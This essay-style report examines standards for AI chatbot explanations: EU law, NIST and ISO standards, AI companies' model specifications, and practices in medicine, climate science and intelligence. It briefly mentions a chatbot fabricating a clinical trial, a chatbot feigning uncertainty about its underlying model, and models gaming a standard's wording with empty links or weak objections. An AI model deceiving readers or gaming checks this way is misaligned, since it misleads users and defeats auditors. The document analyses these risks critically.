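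Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but only of certain decisions. If a bank uses a high-risk system to assess a loan application and then rejects it, the applicant can ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 86*. Someone who stops taking a medicine after asking a chatbot about it has made the decision themselves, so Article 86 does not give them a right to an explanation.

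Even for loans, it is unclear how much practical effect the right has at present. The July amendment did not postpone Article 86, so the article seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations of AI decisions must enable people to challenge those decisions effectively. A company can't meet this test just by supplying a document, because the explanation must contain something the reader can use to contest a mistake. A standard for chatbot answers could similarly require explanations to help the reader reject a wrong answer.

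The Act, as amended by the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires companies to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate AI systems on their behalf. Companies don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, and the duty doesn't cover customers.

### Voluntary standards

In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which companies can follow voluntarily. Under these principles, a system should give reasons for its outputs, make those reasons understandable to the people who will use them, describe accurately how it reached each output, and operate only within the limits of its knowledge.

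NIST's principle of explanation accuracy requires an explanation to reflect how the system reached its answer, so a system that reports exactly how it arrived at a wrong dose satisfies it. Lay users would gain more from the other three principles, particularly the one on knowledge limits, since a chatbot that declines to answer does less harm than one that makes up a clinical trial. But NIST doesn't specify how developers should measure any of the four principles, so two companies could both say they follow them and produce very different answers.

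The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have published joint documents on AI. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes methods of explaining AI systems and the aims of the different people who need explanations. ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) classifies the information an organisation might disclose about a system. A company can use both to plan its documentation, and a customer can write them into a contract, but neither specifies the minimum a chatbot's reply should contain.

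ISO's plain-language standard, ISO 24495-1 (2023), is easier to apply to an individual answer. Its four principles are that readers get what they need and can easily find, understand and use it. It recommends testing documents on readers, which few rules about AI do. Anyone can adopt it, whether for a tax form or a chatbot. But it concerns communication, so a clear, well-organised account of a trial that never took place could do well on most of its guidelines.

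ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English is much stricter. European aerospace companies developed it so that mechanics around the world, many of them not native English speakers, could understand maintenance manuals. It has a dictionary of permitted words, usually with one meaning each. For example, "follow" means "come after", not "obey". Sentences can have at most 20 words in instructions and 25 in descriptions, and writers can't put more than three nouns in a row. Manual writers have to use the standard when a contract requires it.

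These rules would remove several of the constructions that Clark and colleagues found in AI text, including long noun stacks and nouns turned into verbs. Some people already ask chatbots to follow the rules. One user of the forum Hacker News called the resulting text "very clear and understandable", though a bit repetitive. Another planned to apply the rules only to a model's final report, worried that they might harm its earlier work. A third had tried simply telling the model to speak clearly in simple language, and found that this removed too many details. These are anecdotes from people who use AI to write software, and nobody in the discussion tested what readers understood.

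Simplified Technical English would change little in the sentence about the heart drug. The sentence is already simple, and writers may add technical names from their field, such as "composite endpoint", to the dictionary.

### What AI companies ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents that describe how their models should behave. The companies use these documents in training but can revise them at any time, and a user who gets a bad answer can't legally enforce them.

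In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to be open about what they know and how confident they are. It says a model lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change a user's understanding. By that standard, a chatbot that tells a healthy person about the 30% reduction should also say that nearly everyone in the trial had already had a heart attack. But the word "deliberately" makes the rule hard to apply, since a model may leave out that fact only because its answer was short.

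When a model's advice or actions could have many side effects, OpenAI asks it to summarise the key points first and offer a more detailed record on request. On subjects with several defensible views, the model should give the strongest arguments for each and cite sources "when appropriate", which leaves a lot to the model's judgment. The honesty rules are also defaults that explicit instructions can override. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its chatbot to hide which model it runs on, and OpenAI considers it correct for the chatbot to claim it isn't sure.

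In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to express as much confidence as the evidence supports, volunteer information that a user would want, and show reasoning that reflects the reasoning behind its behaviour. Anthropic relies mainly on the model's judgement rather than fixed rules, so the constitution does not prescribe a format for citing sources or expressing uncertainty. This lets Claude fit an answer to its reader, but makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a particular answer complies.

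*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI measured its models' compliance with its Model Spec, using 596 test prompts that cover 225 separate points. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted 6 and 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

The highest score therefore went to the model that did the grading. Guo and Wolfe had people check the scoring guides, but a model may share blind spots with its grader, as it does with other models from the same company. They also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts are simple and not weighted by importance. Above all, the test compares replies with a document, so it does not show whether reading "I'm fairly confident" helped lay people tell right answers from wrong ones.

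### How other professions report their grounds

Medical reviewers, climate scientists and intelligence analysts also write for people who can't examine all the evidence, and their rules for doing so are more specific than those for AI systems.

Reviewers at the World Health Organization and at Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, use a method called GRADE. For each important outcome, its summary-of-findings table gives the risk without and with the treatment, the relative effect and its range, the number of studies and participants, and the certainty of the evidence, from "very low" to "high". Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high". Reviewers lower the rating if the studies had flaws or gave conflicting or imprecise results, if unfavourable studies may have gone unpublished, or if the participants differed from the people the review is about. They give their reasons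 in notes.

Suppose reviewers rated the invented heart-drug trial. They might lower the certainty to "moderate" because the interval is so wide, and write that the drug "probably" prevents events in people who have already had a heart attack. For healthy people, they might lower it again, to "low", because the trial included so few of them, and write that the drug "may" prevent events. The certainty therefore depends on whether the person asking has had a heart attack, even though the trial and its figures are the same.

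The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, asks its authors to use two scales. One rates confidence, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The other expresses probability in fixed terms, so that "very likely" means at least 90%. Each main statement in the summaries for policymakers ends with the numbers of the sections that support it, so a reader can trace it to the longer report.

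Analysts in US intelligence agencies have to follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). It requires them to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, consider alternatives, and separate the information they collected from their own assumptions and judgements. They should also point out what would change their conclusions. The directive has its own scale of probability words, which differs from the IPCC's:

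| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

An analyst who thinks an event has a 60% chance would call it "likely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". A language model has learned from both kinds of writing and many others, so a reader can't know which meaning, if any, its "likely" has.

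A standard for chatbots should require the numerical range for a probability term to appear in the same sentence as the term. Wintle and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements that used the ICD 203 terms. Without definitions, people's interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. This rose to 66% when the range followed the term in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A link to a table of definitions, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the term, did not help substantially.

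These professional formats may not work as well for chatbots. Their usual readers are clinicians, officials and policymakers, who often have advisers to ask. A "moderate" rating from GRADE means that trained reviewers have read the studies and recorded their reasons for the rating. A chatbot can generate the words "moderate certainty" without assessing anything, which makes an unsupported answer look like a careful review.

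### Which requirements have evidence behind them

The professional rules and the experiments on AI answers suggest six things that a standard could require. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Requirement | Similar existing practice | Evidence from readers |
|---|---|---|
| Mark fact, inference and guess | ICD 203 | Some, for doubts about a whole answer |
| Link each claim to a passage | IPCC summaries | Good, if readers can follow the passage |
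| State size and certainty | GRADE tables | Good for understanding, little for catching errors |
| Give the strongest reason to doubt | ICD 203 | Modest |
| Offer a check that the reader can do | Few precedents | Mixed |
| Test the result on lay readers | EU rules for medicine leaflets | Indirect |

Some evidence suggests that marking guesses is useful. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions with help from an AI system. When the system expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The experiment tested expressions of doubt about whole answers, so labels on separate sentences might work differently.

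Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and the model labels 20 as guesses, including 6 of the wrong ones. A reader who checks only the labeled claims can find 6 of the 10 errors with a fifth of the work. But 4 errors remain among the 80 unlabeled claims, and the reader may trust those claims more because they have no label. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that attaching warnings to some false news headlines made people judge the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate. A standard that requires labels should therefore also require the developer to publish how often the unlabeled claims are wrong.

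A standard should require the relevant source passage beside each claim, along with a link to the full source. Irons and colleagues' participants caught most errors when they had the relevant passages in front of them, but people seldom open links. The standard also has to apply to the overall conclusion, which can overstate the evidence even if every sentence is supported.

There is better evidence that numbers in a consistent layout help people understand a result. Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman (2010) gave 33 people at a Cochrane meeting a medical review with or without a summary-of-findings table. On two questions about the results, 93% and 87% of those with the table answered correctly, compared with 44% and 11% of those without it. Those with the table also found key information in about 90 seconds on average, compared with four minutes for the others. The group was small and knew far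 more about medical reviews than most patients, though trials of facts boxes have found gains among the general public too. These studies do not show that readers would notice if the numbers were wrong.

The evidence for including a reason to doubt comes from experiments in which showing people arguments for and against an answer made them accept somewhat fewer wrong answers. An objection helps only if it is specific. "This is one trial, and almost nobody in it was like you" gives a healthy reader something to act on, while "research in this area is ongoing" could follow any medical claim.

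A suggested check can also be too hard to use. Recchia and colleagues gave freelancers lists of points to look up, but the lists did not improve the freelancers' verdicts. A patient can compare a dose with the leaflet in the box, but can't assess how researchers chose an endpoint. When readers can't feasibly check a claim themselves, the AI system should tell them so and name the kind of specialist who could. This proposal is reasonable but has little direct evidence behind it.

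A requirement to test explanations on lay readers would apply to developers, not to individual answers. EU law provides a precedent by requiring drug companies to consult patients about the leaflets that come with medicines. Under the European Commission's readability guideline, 90% of readers should be able to find a piece of information, and 90% of those should understand it. That is 81% overall, or about 16 people in a test of 20. Even a test this small screens out poor leaflets. If only 60% of readers could find and understand a point, 16 or more out of 20 would succeed about 5% of the time.

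Unlike a leaflet, which stays the same after it is tested, a chatbot writes a new answer every time. Its developer would therefore have to test a sample of answers for each subject and repeat the test when the model changes. The sample would need to include convincing wrong answers, as would a test of a training method.

The strongest case for a standard written now is to require displayed passages, numbers for size and certainty, and tests on lay readers. The first two have helped people in experiments, and tests can show when they stop helping. Labels for guesses, reasons to doubt and suggested checks are plausible additions, but developers should test them on readers before they become compulsory.

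### What such an answer would cost

Here is how a chatbot might answer the question about the heart drug under these requirements, using the invented figures:

> In one trial, 20 in every 1,000 people without the drug had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease within five years, compared with 14 of those who took it. The results also fit a figure as low as 10 or as high as 19 for people taking the drug. The trial found no difference in deaths overall, and 3 more people in every 1,000 had serious bleeding with the drug. Almost everyone in the trial had already had a heart attack. If you haven't, you would probably benefit less, but the trial didn't test this. Your doctor can estimate your risk.

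This takes about 100 words, compared with 15 for the original sentence, and it would still need the passage from the trial report. That is too much detail for a trivia question. A standard could reserve the full set of requirements for answers that people may act on in medicine, law or finance, where half a minute of reading is worthwhile. OpenAI's idea of putting the key points first also helps, if the developer chooses them carefully. Anything that could reverse a reader's decision has to be visible. The list of studies and the method of analysis can go behind a button.

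A more serious objection is that developers could meet every requirement without helping anyone. If the chatbot had made up the trial, the longer answer would be more convincing than the original and just as false, and readers' approval would not expose the problem. In *Writing Better Software Explanations*, Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues (2026) built a guideline from the features that people rated most useful in software explanations. Six professionals then wrote explanations with and without an AI tool that applied the guideline, and 17 users were more satisfied with the ones written with the tool. This is a sensible way to improve customer support, where the writer already knows the right answer. But it doesn't measure whether readers understood the text or would have noticed an error in it, so a standard has to measure both directly.

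Requirements like these could also shift work and blame to users. A company that prints "check this with your doctor" under every answer may feel less need to get the answer right. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) gives some reason for concern. In its experiment, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose their interest, they gave more exaggerated advice, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. AI companies might not react the same way, but a standard can guard against this risk by limiting a system's error rate regardless of any warnings or checks that come with its answers.

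Models may also learn to satisfy the wording of a standard without serving its purpose. A program can count links far more easily than a person can judge whether the linked pages support the claims, so a developer who rewards the count will probably get many links of little value. A model that has to give "the strongest reason to doubt" can choose a weak one, and a lay reader will not know that a stronger one exists. Auditors could catch this by asking a specialist to write the most important objection before seeing the model's answer, then checking whether the answer mentions it. They would need to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, because a developer who knew them could train the model to do well only on those.
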